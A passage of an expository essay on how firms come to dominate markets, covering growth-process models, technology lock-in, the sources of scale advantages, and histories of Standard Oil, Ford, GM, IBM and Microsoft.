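*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (Iyer, 2024) credits the proof to Herman Rubin. The proof replaces the competition with two independent clocks, one for each firm. A firm's clock rings whenever it gains a customer. While the firm has j customers, the wait for the next ring follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/f(j), so the chance of a ring in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has been since the last one.

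If the firms have x and y customers, the first firm's clock rings first with probability f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)), which is also its probability of winning the next customer in the original model. The time left on the other clock has the same distribution as if that clock had just started, so the rule also holds for the customer after that. The two clocks therefore produce each sequence of winners with the same probability as the original model, even though neither clock affects the other.

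The sum of a firm's waiting times is the clock time it takes to gain infinitely many customers. If the sum of 1/f(j) is finite, this total is finite for both firms, but the two totals are random and have zero probability of being equal. When the faster firm reaches infinitely many customers, the slower one still has a finite number, and every customer after the slower firm's last one has gone to the faster firm. If the sum of 1/f(j) is infinite, neither firm gains infinitely many customers in finite time, and both keep gaining customers forever. Clock time is only a mathematical device, so the argument doesn't require a real firm to have infinitely many customers. Iyer extends the approach to waiting times that are not exponential.

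This condition depends only on how f behaves at very large sizes. Suppose f(j) equals j^1.5 up to a million customers and is proportional to j after that. The sum is infinite, so there is no monopoly, however strong the early advantage was. The shares settle close to where they were when the advantage ended.

### A leader with 51 per cent of the market

Suppose one firm has 5,100 customers and its rival has 4,900. Let a be half the total, here 5,000, and write the leader's size as a + λ√a. Its lead over the halfway point is 100 and √5,000 is about 70.7, so λ is about 1.41. By a theorem of Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer (2004), in *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, when p is above 1 the leader eventually wins with probability close to

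Φ(λ√(4p−2)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. It comes from the two clocks. The difference between the firms' total waiting times follows a bell curve whose mean favours the leader by 2λ·a^(1/2−p) and whose variance is 2a^(1−2p)/(2p−1). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives λ√(4p−2).

The approximation is good even for small markets. For two firms with 101 and 99 customers and p = 2, Mitzenmacher and colleagues calculated a 59.55 per cent chance that the leader wins outright, while the formula gives 59.70 per cent. At p = 1, neither firm wins outright, and the same formula gives the chance that the leader ends up permanently ahead.

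The next table combines these probabilities with the time that dominance takes, found by integrating dx/dy = (x/y)^p from the starting sizes.

| Exponent p | Chance that the 51% firm ends up ahead | Doublings of the market until it has 60% | Until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | Share stays near 51% | Share stays near 51% |
| 1.1 | 98.6% | 33 | 59 |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 3 | 7 |

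At p = 1.1, the initial leader will almost certainly stay ahead, but it would not dominate a market of any realistic size. After 20 doublings, the market would have more than ten billion customers, which is more than the number of people alive, and the leader would have only about 54 per cent of them. Increasing returns account for only a small part of the leader's safety, since with p = 1 it would still stay ahead 97.7 per cent of the time.

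The leader's chance depends on the number of customers as well as its share of them. If the firms had 51 and 49 customers instead of 5,100 and 4,900, the leader's chance at p = 1.1 would be about 59 per cent. It would also be about 59 per cent in the larger market if customers arrived in blocks of 100 and everyone in a block made the same choice, because the firms would then have only 51 and 49 blocks. Large firms' growth fluctuates more than it would if their customers chose independently. This finding suggests that real customers often choose in blocks, so 98.6 per cent is probably too high for a real firm with 5,100 customers.

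Outcomes vary much more when firms start with almost no customers. If two firms have one customer each and p is 2, the chance that all later customers go to the same firm is about 54 per cent. Drinea and colleagues calculated that by the time such a market has 1,000 customers, there is an 86 per cent chance that one of the firms has five or fewer. At p = 1.1, there is still more than one chance in five that neither firm has over 80 per cent of the market after a million customers.

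*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2005) shows that, in general, the chance that neither firm has pulled clearly ahead by the time there are n customers falls in proportion to n^(1−p). To halve that chance, the market has to grow fourfold if p is 1.5, and about a thousandfold if p is 1.1. Once a firm has a clear majority of a large market, its share very rarely falls much below what it was at that point.

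The strength of the feedback also affects how many customers the losing firm ends up with. If the firms start with 200 and 100 customers, the equation implies that the smaller one levels off at about 200 when p is 2 and about 1,165 when p is 1.5, however large the market becomes. Drinea and colleagues did exact calculations for p = 2 and found that the smaller firm had 201 customers on average when the market reached a million.

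### How a market can lock in the worse technology

In the balls-in-bins model, both firms are equally good, so it makes no difference to customers which one wins. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur asked what happens when customers have preferences and one option may be better. He considered two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive in random order, and half naturally prefer A while half prefer B.

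Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. With no previous adopters, people who prefer A get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and people who prefer B get the reverse. Every ten adopters of a technology raise its payoff by 1 for everyone. At first, each person chooses their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its lead adds more than 2 to its payoff relative to B's, so even people who prefer B choose A. From then on, A's lead grows with every arrival.

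One technology is certain to win in this way, on average after a little over 400 adopters. Each has an even chance at the start, but if A gets ten adopters ahead, its chance rises to about three-quarters. A technology is also more likely to win if its supporters prefer it more strongly. If A's supporters preferred it by 4 instead of 2, they would not switch until B was more than 40 adopters ahead, and A would win about two times in three.

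Dominance comes much faster here than in the balls-in-bins model with p = 1.1. The two technologies have nearly equal shares when lock-in occurs, but every later adopter makes the same choice, so the winner has about 90 per cent once the market is five times as large as it was at lock-in. This is partly because Arthur assumes, for simplicity, that everyone who prefers B switches at exactly the same gap. People with a wide range of preferences would switch gradually.

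Small subsidies do little after lock-in. If A is 50 ahead, even B's natural supporters get 3 more from A, so a subsidy of 2 for choosing B changes nobody's choice. A subsidy above 7 would win over every new adopter, including A's supporters. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the argument, Arthur (1983) warned that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance therefore has very little margin for error.

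So far, neither technology has been better for everyone. In a second example of Arthur's, which Puffert also describes, all adopters are alike. Technology A has a payoff of 10 at first, which rises by 1 with every ten adopters, while B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A. That makes A more attractive and leaves B at 4, so everyone else chooses A too. After 90 adopters, A's payoff is 19, but if they had all chosen B, its payoff would be 31. Chance has no role here. Adopters end up with the worse technology because each considers only the payoff available today.

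Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that someone could profit by preventing such a mistake. If a company owned B, it could pay early adopters to choose it. In this example, the first adopter would need a payment of 6 and each later one slightly less, for a total of about 63 by the twentieth. After that, adopters would choose B without a subsidy. B would be worth 22 to the sixtieth adopter, compared with 10 for the still unused A, so the owner could charge a good deal for it.

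This objection is strong when somebody owns the better technology and can see how good it will become, but Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology. Puffert replies that the owner of a new technology often does not know how far it will improve, and that lock-in may happen before anyone finds out. Arthur also found that lock-in can be stronger when adopters try to predict what others will choose, because people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it now. Whether real markets have locked in bad technologies is a historical question, and the best-known case, the QWERTY keyboard, is still in dispute.

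### Exit, switching, new products and strategy

In the balls-in-bins model, no customer ever leaves. Suppose instead that the market stays at 10,000 customers and each one chooses again about once a year, still with p = 1.1. A typical leader starting from 51 per cent would then reach 90 per cent in about 41 years if it kept its lead. But later choices now matter as much as early ones, so luck has more chances to overturn the lead, and the leader's probability of winning falls from 98.6 to about 74 per cent. With p = 1, switching eventually leaves a single firm by luck alone. From an even start, this takes about 7,000 years on average with 10,000 customers and about 70 years with 100.

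If two firms follow Gibrat's law, the ratio of their sizes wanders without limit, so one will eventually become too small to cover its fixed costs. When it closes, the survivor gets the whole market, even though size never helped it grow. New products can erase a lead. A firm with 5,100 customers for its old product may start level with its rivals on the next one, making the contest as unpredictable as it was when each firm had one customer. Arthur also noted that two technologies can go on sharing a market if the gains from adoption run out.

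The firms in these models also do nothing to change their odds, whereas real firms cut prices, sign exclusive contracts and buy their competitors. Suppose three firms have 4,500, 4,000 and 1,500 customers. Under the balls-in-bins rule with p = 1.5, the first firm is the most likely to win. If the second buys the third, it has 5,500 customers to the first's 4,500, and the first's chance of winning falls to practically zero by Mitzenmacher and colleagues' formula.

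## Where scale advantages come from and when they run out

In the growth law and the balls-in-bins model, the exponent p stands for everything that makes size an advantage. A real firm's size advantage can come from several sources, only some of which fade as the market grows. Five common sources are fixed costs, spending on research or advertising, experience, the presence of other users, and data collected from users.

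### Fixed costs

A fixed cost, such as the printer's $1,000 for setting up a job, stays the same however much the firm produces. If the fixed cost is F and each unit costs a further c, the average cost of producing q units is

F/q + c.

Suppose the fixed cost, F, is 100 and the cost of each additional unit, c, is 1. A firm selling 60 units has an average cost of 2.67, which is 24 per cent below the 3.50 of a rival selling 40. If both firms sell ten times as much, their average costs are 1.17 and 1.25, and the gap is under 7 per cent. At a hundred times the original sales, the gap is under 1 per cent. The larger firm still has 60 per cent of the market but has lost nearly all of its cost advantage.

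An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water supply is a standard example, since a second company would have to lay its own pipes under the same streets. In the numerical example, a single firm always avoids a second fixed cost of 100, so the industry is a natural monopoly at any size. But when the market is large, a second firm can be at almost no disadvantage. Splitting the market between two firms raises total cost by 50 per cent when customers buy 100 units, but by only 1 per cent when they buy 10,000.

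In many industries, average cost stops falling once output reaches a certain level, which economists call the minimum efficient scale. If that scale is 5 per cent of the market, there is room for twenty firms producing at the lowest possible average cost. Engineers can estimate it from the cost of building and running plants of different sizes. In 1958 Stigler proposed the survivor test, which identifies the sizes of firm that gain market share over time. It needs no cost data, but it cannot distinguish low costs from other reasons for success.

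The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete. *The Economics of Entry* (2001) sets out a model in which each firm first decides whether to pay an entry cost κ that it can never recover. If N firms enter, each then earns φS/N², where S is customers' total spending and φ is 0 for an all-out price war and 1 for the milder competition that Cournot described. Firms enter until this profit falls to κ, so

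N = √(φS/κ).

With S = 400, κ = 4 and φ = 1, the market holds ten firms. A market four times as large holds twenty rather than forty, because each entrant also lowers prices. This formula probably understates entry into larger markets. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) summarises research on isolated rural markets in the United States, where the number of firms grew more slowly than market size only until there were three to five firms, then grew in proportion to it.

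If φ falls from 1 to 0.25, the ten firms become five. Tougher competition can therefore make a market more concentrated. In 1956, when nearly half of British manufacturing industry had agreements restricting competition, Parliament passed a law against them. Symeonidis (1999), in *Price Competition and Market Structure*, compared the industries that lost their agreements with industries that had never had significant ones. In industries without heavy research or advertising, the end of the agreements raised the combined share of the five largest firms by about 6 percentage points. So a rise in concentration may be due to firms starting to compete on price rather than to growing advantages of scale.

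William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that even a single seller may be unable to overcharge. In a contestable market, as Stiglitz (1987) summarises it, one firm serves everybody at a price equal to its average cost, because a higher price would attract an entrant. Suppose one firm in the numerical example sells all 100 units at an average cost of 2. If it charges 2.50, a newcomer with the same average cost can offer 2.40, take every customer, make a profit of 40 and leave when the first firm responds.

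The newcomer must be able to recover its fixed cost when it leaves, as an airline can by flying the same aircraft on another route. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it. The first firm has already spent its 80, so it can cut its price to 1.20 before it would do better to close. A newcomer that expects this price cut stays out, and the price stays at 2.50. If firms would fight an all-out price war after entry, any sunk cost is enough to leave one seller charging the monopoly price. Stiglitz points out that research spending is mostly sunk, so contestability is a weak defence of a leader whose advantage comes from research.

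*Market Concentration, Contestability, and Sunk Costs* (Kessides, 1990) found that sunk costs explain a substantial part of the differences in concentration between industries, even after allowing for technology. But sunk costs also discourage firms from leaving. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* found, across 31 chemical products, that those with higher sunk costs relative to variable costs had more producers. A firm that cannot resell its plant may as well keep running it, so a leader with lower costs can face the same rivals for decades. Where contestability holds, it restrains only the leader's price, so the market may still have a single seller.

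### Research and advertising

Technology largely determines what a basic plant costs, but firms choose how much to spend on research and advertising. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost and argued that it can keep a growing market from splitting among more and more firms. A better product earns more in a larger market, so firms spend more on improving it, and the cost of competing rises as the market grows.

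Ellickson states the argument as a theorem. Suppose that a firm spending K times as much as any rival could always earn at least a fraction a of the market's total sales, S, before subtracting that spending. Then the largest firm's share cannot fall below a floor that is the same for every S.

The proof is short. Let F be the spending of the firm that spends most, and let s be its share. The firm has to cover F out of its sales, so F is at most sS. A newcomer could spend KF and earn at least aS. If no newcomer finds this worthwhile, then

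aS ≤ KF ≤ KsS, and so s ≥ a/K.

If a firm could earn 30 per cent of a market's sales by spending three times as much as any other firm, at least one firm must have a share of 10 per cent or more, however large the market is.

A floor of 10 per cent is a long way from dominance. How many firms remain depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In one of Sutton's examples, buyers compare quality per dollar, and in a large market each 1 per cent improvement in quality requires about γ per cent more spending. Each firm raises its quality until the extra profit no longer covers the extra spending, and new firms enter until profits just cover costs. Solving these two conditions together shows that, as the market grows, the number of firms approaches the N for which

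(N − 1)²/N = γ/2.

If γ is 4.5, the market settles at four firms, and if γ is 16.2, it settles at ten. The number of firms can either rise or fall to this level. *The Economics of Entry* explains that when the basic cost of entry is low, many firms can enter a small market before they start competing to improve quality, and further growth then drives some of them out.

Research also gives the larger firm an advantage that does not shrink as the market grows. If two firms with sales of 60 and 40 spend the same fraction of sales on research, the larger spends 50 per cent more. With γ at 4.5, its product is about 9 per cent better. After both firms have grown tenfold, its product is still about 9 per cent better, while the cost advantage in the earlier example has shrunk from 24 per cent to less than 7.

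This advantage runs out when customers stop caring about further improvements, and it is weak where the market consists of many separate niches. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), uses alpha for the highest value of a/K that a firm can achieve. *Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education, describes alpha as the power to leverage research and development. Makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases, do a great deal of research. But different uses call for different kinds of meter, and research on one kind does little for the others, so alpha is low and no firm can win most of the market by spending more on research. In colour film, by contrast, a better product could win customers from nearly every rival.

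Sutton's first evidence came from twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Supermarkets allow a cleaner test because every city is a separate market. Ellickson compared them with small grocery stores in US metropolitan areas. Supermarkets compete by building bigger stores with a wider selection, while grocery stores compete mainly on location. As cities get larger, the minimum combined share of the four largest firms levels off above 30 per cent for supermarkets but falls below 10 per cent for grocery stores. The supermarket minimum was about the same in 1998 as in 1972, although chains had grown enormously. Ellickson's later paper, *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?*, found that four to six firms take most of the sales in each of 51 US markets, whatever its size. Larger markets have more firms, but the additional ones are fringe firms with low-quality stores.

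The pattern also appears outside American retail. Román (2010), in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, found that in Chile concentration falls with market size in other retail trades but not among supermarkets. In Symeonidis's British data, larger markets were less concentrated except where firms spent heavily on advertising or research, and Marín Uribe and Siotis (2002), in *Innovation and Market Structure*, found strong support for Sutton's theory in the chemical industry. This is good evidence for a floor on concentration, but not that one firm pulls away from the rest, since four supermarket chains with 8 per cent each would together be above a floor of 30 per cent.

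### Learning by doing

Workers get faster at a job they have done before. The American aircraft engineer T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that the inputs needed to build an aeroplane fell steadily with the number already built. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, gives the usual formula for labour,

L = A·E^θ,

where L is the hours needed for the next plane, E is experience, measured as the number built so far, and A and θ are constants, with θ negative. Wright's estimates became the "20 per cent learning curve", on which each doubling of E cuts L by a fifth, so θ is about −0.32. To estimate θ, researchers plot the logarithm of hours against the logarithm of past output and measure the slope.

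On this curve, a firm that has built 60 planes needs 12 per cent fewer hours for the next one than a firm that has built 40, and the gap is still 12 per cent when they have built 600 and 400. But if the lead stays at a fixed number of planes, the advantage shrinks as both firms build more. A firm that has built 200 planes to its rival's 100 needs 20 per cent fewer hours for the next one, but when the totals are 1,100 and 1,000 the difference is 3 per cent.

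Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modelled how firms decide how much to produce when they take learning into account. Suppose a firm plans to build 64 planes, the first costs 100, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20 per cent. The last plane then costs about 26. Accepting one more order at the start also adds only about 26 to the firm's total cost, ignoring interest, because the firm ends up building a 65th plane. The firm can therefore sensibly sell early planes for much less than they cost to build. A firm that expects to sell more planes can charge even less, which helps it win those orders.

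In Spence's worked examples, entry was hardest when learning was moderately fast. If costs fall very slowly with experience, the leader gains little advantage, and if they fall very quickly, a follower soon catches up.

Setting prices by expected future costs is also risky. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, against fierce competition from the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Benkard reports that the price rarely exceeded even marginal cost, and the programme lost several billion dollars.

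By the 112th plane, Lockheed needed only a sixth as many labor hours as for the first. Then the hours rose again, contrary to Wright's curve. Benkard found that neither a strike in 1977 nor the costs of changing the rate of production accounted for the rise. The best explanation was that the company had lost some of what it had learned. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and workers whom Lockheed laid off took their skills with them. Seniority rules made this worse, since filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

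Benkard estimated that the company kept only 61 per cent of its experience from the start of a year to the end. About 70 per cent carried over to a new version of the plane, and the first plane of that version needed about 25 per cent more labour than one of the old version would have. These figures are probably too pessimistic for most industries, because aircraft workers repeat some tasks only rarely and few companies have such disruptive seniority rules.

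If Benkard's estimate is right, less than 1 per cent of a firm's experience is left after ten years, so an old head start gives almost no advantage and current output matters more. With steady production, experience levels off at roughly two years' output. A firm making 60 planes a year then has 50 per cent more experience than one making 40, and on Benkard's steeper curve it needs about 23 per cent fewer hours per plane. The leader keeps this advantage only while it keeps winning more orders, and can lose it to the rival after a few bad years. Competitors also pick up some of what a firm learns.

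### Network effects

A product has network effects if people value it more when others use it. A telephone is useless to its only owner. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro published the standard model in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). In it, people differ in how much they want the basic product, but everyone places the same additional value v(n) on belonging to a network of n users. Buyers form expectations about how large each network will be, the firms choose their outputs, and in equilibrium the expectations turn out to be correct. A firm's sales are then

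x = B + v(n) − z,

where z is the total sales of all firms and B is the amount by which the keenest buyer's valuation of the basic product exceeds its unit cost. The right-hand side is also the firm's profit on each unit, so its total profit is x².

Suppose there are two firms whose products do not work together, so that n is each firm's own sales. Let B be 52 and v(n) be 10√n. Three outcomes are possible:

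- Each firm sells about 38.
- One firm sells 64 and the other sells 4.
- One firm sells about 67 and the other sells nothing.

Products, costs and tastes are the same in all three cases. If buyers expect one network to be large, they pay more to join it, and it becomes large. A firm with 94 per cent of such a market may have no advantage except that people expect it to win, and its position could collapse if that expectation changed.

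The strength of network effects depends on how quickly a network's value rises with its size, and that rate is disputed. Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, argued that value rises with the square of the number of users, because n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The mathematicians Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly replied in 2005 that most of those pairs of users have nothing to say to each other. If a user's most valuable contact is worth 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, each user's contacts are worth about ln n in total, and the whole network is worth about n·ln n.

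If one network has 60 million users and another has 40 million, the larger is worth 50 per cent more to each user by Metcalfe's law but only about 2 per cent more by Odlyzko and Tilly's. If networks grew in proportion to their total value, p would be 2 under the first law and about 1.06 under the second.

Metcalfe showed in 2013 that his law fitted Facebook's revenue over its first decade. But Facebook was also improving its product and selling more advertising during those years, so we can't use its history to separate the effect of size from the effect of time. For most networks, Odlyzko and Tilly's assumption that contacts differ greatly in value is more believable. Someone whose friends all use the smaller service may not care that a larger one has 20 million more users.

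The advantage of a larger network also shrinks when people use several networks, which economists call multihoming. If two networks have 60 and 40 users and no overlap, the larger one gives access to 50 per cent more people. If half of each network's users also join the other, the totals become 80 and 70, and the larger network's advantage falls to 14 per cent. In markets with two sides, the effect depends on which sides multihome. If drivers use two ride-hailing apps but each passenger uses only one, each app is still the only way to reach its own passengers, and it can charge drivers more for that access.

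Connecting the networks removes the advantage of having the larger one. In the numerical example, if the two products worked together, every buyer would benefit from the combined network and each firm would sell about 51. If the firms had been selling 38 each, each firm's profit would rise from about 1,430 to 2,600. If one had been selling 64 and the other 4, the smaller firm's profit would rise from 16 to 2,600, while the larger firm's would fall from 4,096 to 2,600. Katz and Shapiro likewise concluded that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society, and that firms with small networks tend to want it. Where one network already dominates, a regulator will usually have to require the connection.

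### Data from users

A search engine can record which results people click on and use that data to improve its rankings. More users therefore bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. This resembles a network effect, but it works even if people don't care how many others use the product, as long as they notice that it is better.

*Competing with Big Data* (2021), by the economists Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, models two firms that repeatedly decide how much to spend on quality. The more users a firm had in the previous period, the less it costs to improve its quality. Under mild conditions, one firm ends up with the market. After that neither firm innovates much, because the loser has little hope of catching up and so poses little threat to the winner. If the firms have to share their user data, one firm does not necessarily take over the market.

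Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, applied a similar idea to companies that sell access to large language models. In their model, a company's stock of useful data D changes at the rate

ηQ − μD,

where Q is how much people use its model, η is the amount of useful data gained from each unit of use, and μ is the rate at which old data lose their value. They conclude that firms of equal size can coexist if η/μ is below some threshold, and that above it a small lead grows until one firm has the market.

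Zhang and Zhang's algebra does not quite support this. Their condition depends on the ratio ηQ/(μD), but in a steady state a company gains data as fast as it loses them, so this ratio equals 1 for any η and μ. The condition then depends on how readily customers switch to a better model, how much data improve a model, and how quickly a lead wears away. These seem to be the right factors to examine, but Zhang and Zhang assumed or calibrated their values and did not test whether a real market behaves this way.

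The main reason to doubt that data produce dominance is their diminishing returns. When a firm estimates an average from n independent observations, its typical error is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose a product's error rate is 1/√n. With 60 observations the rate is 12.9 per cent, and with 40 it is 15.8 per cent, so users might notice the difference. With 6,000 and 4,000 observations the rates are 1.3 and 1.6 per cent, and few users would notice the difference.

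Patrick Bajari and colleagues tested whether more data improved Amazon's sales forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019). Forecasts for a product improved the longer Amazon had been selling it, but by less and less. Data on more products in the same category made almost no difference. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied search engines that had shortened how long they kept records of past searches, and found little evidence that their search results became less accurate.

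These findings may not apply to every kind of data. One more record of a query that only ten people have typed may help a search engine a great deal, even though one more weather search adds almost nothing to a billion others. Larger firms see more of these rare cases. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi (2023), who studied searches on Yahoo, also found that the engine learned faster from repeated queries when it had longer histories of the users making them. Different kinds of data can therefore make each other more valuable, which delays diminishing returns.

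The advantage a firm gets from data also depends on whose experience the data improve. If a music service learns one listener's tastes, that listener has a reason to stay, but the service gets no better for anyone else. Such data help a firm keep customers but do little to win new ones, whereas data that improve the product for everybody help with both. A firm can measure this broader improvement by rebuilding its product with half the data and seeing how much worse it gets.

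| Source of advantage | What to measure | Sign that it is exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Minimum efficient scale as a fraction of the market, and how much of the cost is sunk | Rivals' average costs are within a few per cent of the leader's |
| Research and advertising | How much a firm gains by outspending its rivals, and whether work on one product helps to sell others | Firms that spend less keep their customers |
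| Learning by doing | Cost per unit against recent output as well as total past output | Further doublings of experience no longer lower costs |
| Network effects | What another user is worth to existing users, and how many people use rival networks too | New users join small networks as readily as large ones |
| Data from users | Product quality with all the data, half of it and a quarter of it, and how fast old data lose value | Users cannot tell the difference when the data double |

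## What the history of firms and industries shows

Fixed costs, research, experience, networks and user data have each helped a firm gain a dominant share of its market. Some of these leads lasted longer than others. Standard Oil and Ford lost much of their share within a few decades, IBM kept its old market but lost the one that replaced it, and Microsoft has led personal-computer operating systems for more than thirty years. It is hard to credit size alone for any of these firms' success, because they also bought rivals, made exclusive deals and sometimes had the better product.

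### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's company had about a tenth of American oil-refining capacity in 1870 and 90 to 95 per cent by 1880. Vernon, in *The Standard Oil Story*, attributes its early rise to the size of its refineries. A tank's volume grows faster than its surface area, so a large tank needs less steel per barrel, and it may need no more operators than a small one. Vernon estimates that the firm's output rose about 20-fold between 1865 and 1872, and that its unit costs could have fallen by more than 85 per cent. That looks high, because if a tank's cost is proportional to its surface area, one with 20 times the volume costs about 7.4 times as much, a saving of only 63 per cent per barrel.

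Standard Oil's advantage came only partly from cheaper refining. From 1868 the railroads gave Standard rebates on the oil it shipped, and later they sometimes paid it a fee on its competitors' shipments too. Crane, in *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, attributes much of Rockefeller's dominance to these payments. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, explain that the railroads had agreed to divide the oil traffic, and that Standard enforced the agreement by moving its shipments between lines until each had its agreed share. In return, the railroads gave Standard favorable terms and helped it acquire other refineries. On this account, Standard's dominance depended more on transport, where entry was difficult, than on refining.

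Historians also disagree about how Standard dealt with its remaining rivals. In 1911 the US Supreme Court found that it had cut prices locally to suppress competition, among other offences, and ordered its dissolution. In 1958 the economist John McGee reexamined the trial record and reported finding no case in which Standard had used predatory pricing, selling below cost to drive out a rival. He thought Standard had instead bought its competitors at a time when merger law was weak. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs. When a former employee testified that a price war had ruined a dealer in Paris, Illinois, and a current employee denied it, McGee did not look further. These objections show that McGee failed to clear Standard, but they don't prove it was guilty. In either case, Standard's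 market share overstates how much it gained from lower costs, because some of that share came from buying rivals or bankrupting them.

Standard's share of refining capacity then fell for thirty years. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) puts it at 82 per cent in 1899, 70 in 1906 and 64 in 1911. Standard was still growing quickly. The industry's refined output rose about eightfold between 1880 and 1909. If capacity kept pace, Standard's grew about sixfold, while that of the rest of the industry, which started with 5 to 10 per cent of the total, grew roughly thirtyfold or more. Much of that growth came from new firms, so it doesn't show that any particular small refiner outgrew Standard.

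New oil fields let competitors into the industry. In the 1870s nearly all American crude came from western Pennsylvania, where Standard Oil controlled the pipelines. Production then spread to Ohio and Indiana, California, the Gulf Coast and the mid-continent. Williamson and colleagues judge that once newcomers could get crude, neither the capital required nor economies of scale kept them out of drilling and refining. In 1911 Standard still handled 78 per cent of the crude from the old Appalachian fields, but only 44 per cent in the mid-continent, 29 per cent in California and 10 per cent on the Gulf Coast.

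Demand also shifted away from lamp kerosene, Standard's main product, which fell from 86 per cent of the value of refined products in 1879 to 45 per cent in 1909. Gulf Coast crude yielded little kerosene, which was one reason Standard mostly stayed out of the region. The newcomers sold this crude as fuel oil, and Standard's share of fuel oil sales fell from 85 per cent in 1899 to 31 per cent in the years before the break-up.

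### Ford and General Motors

Ford's cost advantage owed much less to acquisitions. The company launched the Model T in 1908 and moved it to a moving assembly line in 1913, which within months cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from 12.5 hours to 2 hours 38 minutes. In 1914, Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, while all other American carmakers together made 286,770 with 66,350 (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025, *The Model T*). That is about 20 cars per worker at Ford and 4 at the others, although the comparison is rough because carmakers differed in how many parts they bought from suppliers. Ford passed much of the saving on to buyers, and the price of a Model T fell by about half between 1909 and 1915 and by half again by 1921.

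By then Ford had about 60 per cent of American car and truck sales, and Chevrolet, the cheapest brand of General Motors (GM), had about 4 per cent. Alfred Sloan, who led GM for most of the next three decades, later wrote that "it would have been suicidal to compete with him head on". GM instead priced Chevrolets above the Model T and offered more comfort for the money. It also let its brands share parts, so each could benefit from the others' production volume. Chevrolet roughly matched Ford's unit costs in 1926 or 1927.

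Ford had kept to one basic design. Half the cars on American roads in 1926 were Fords, so anyone who only wanted cheap transport could buy a used one. Clarke's *Trust and power* describes how the Model T's falling market share forced Henry Ford to stop producing it in 1927 and showed that a low price was not enough to sustain sales. GM took first place that year. Ford recovered briefly with the Model A, but Hounshell (1999), in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions*, reports that the company's share fell from about 42 per cent in 1930 to below 20 per cent in 1941.

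The growth law gives some idea of how strong Ford's advantage of scale could have been. In 1921 Chevrolet had a fifteenth of Ford's sales. To gain share from there, it had to be about 31 per cent better than Ford if p was 1.1, and 15 times better if p was 2. A 15-fold difference between two makers of cheap cars is hard to believe. However, GM's other brands could pay for Chevrolet's expansion, so its true handicap was smaller than the 15-to-1 sales ratio implies.

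The American car industry kept concentrating even as its leader changed. The number of carmakers fell from several hundred at the start of the century to a few dozen by 1929, and by Hounshell's figures GM, Ford and Chrysler raised their combined share from 84.7 per cent in 1946 to 95.6 per cent in 1955. Large fixed costs evidently drove out small producers but did not determine which large producer would win, as one would expect if the advantage of size runs out at a scale that several firms can reach.

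Helper and Henderson (2014) report that General Motors' share of the US market fell from 46 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2009, when it went bankrupt. GM declined despite being much larger than Toyota and Honda when they entered the American market. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, an earlier version of the same article, attributes the decline to GM's failure to understand its competitors or respond to them effectively. It calls the usual explanation, the cost of workers' pensions and health care, seriously incomplete. An early warning sign was the fall in large cars' share of American sales from 71.5 per cent in 1967 to 57.8 per cent in 1972, before the oil crisis, according to figures from the National Academies.

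### IBM, Microsoft and Google

IBM had roughly 70 per cent of the American computer market in the 1960s. Its System/360 line, announced in 1964, let customers move their software to a larger IBM machine but not to most rivals' machines, so the software they had already written kept them with IBM. No competitor ever took the mainframe market away, and IBM still sells most of the world's mainframes. But it lost the lead in computing as a whole because buyers moved to smaller machines, where mainframe software was no help.

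IBM saw the change coming and launched its own personal computer in 1981. To save time, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to license the system to others. Compaq and many other firms soon sold computers that ran the same programs. The network effect was as strong as before, but it now favoured Microsoft and Intel, which owned the standard, instead of IBM. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 and sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005.

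Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found in 1999 that Microsoft had held more than 90 per cent of the market for Intel-compatible PC operating systems for a decade. Developers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and users chose it because it had the most programs. IBM's competing system, OS/2 Warp, peaked at 10 per cent of the market and about 2,500 programs, while Windows had tens of thousands. Microsoft also used restrictive contracts against Netscape, whose web browser might have let programs run on any operating system.

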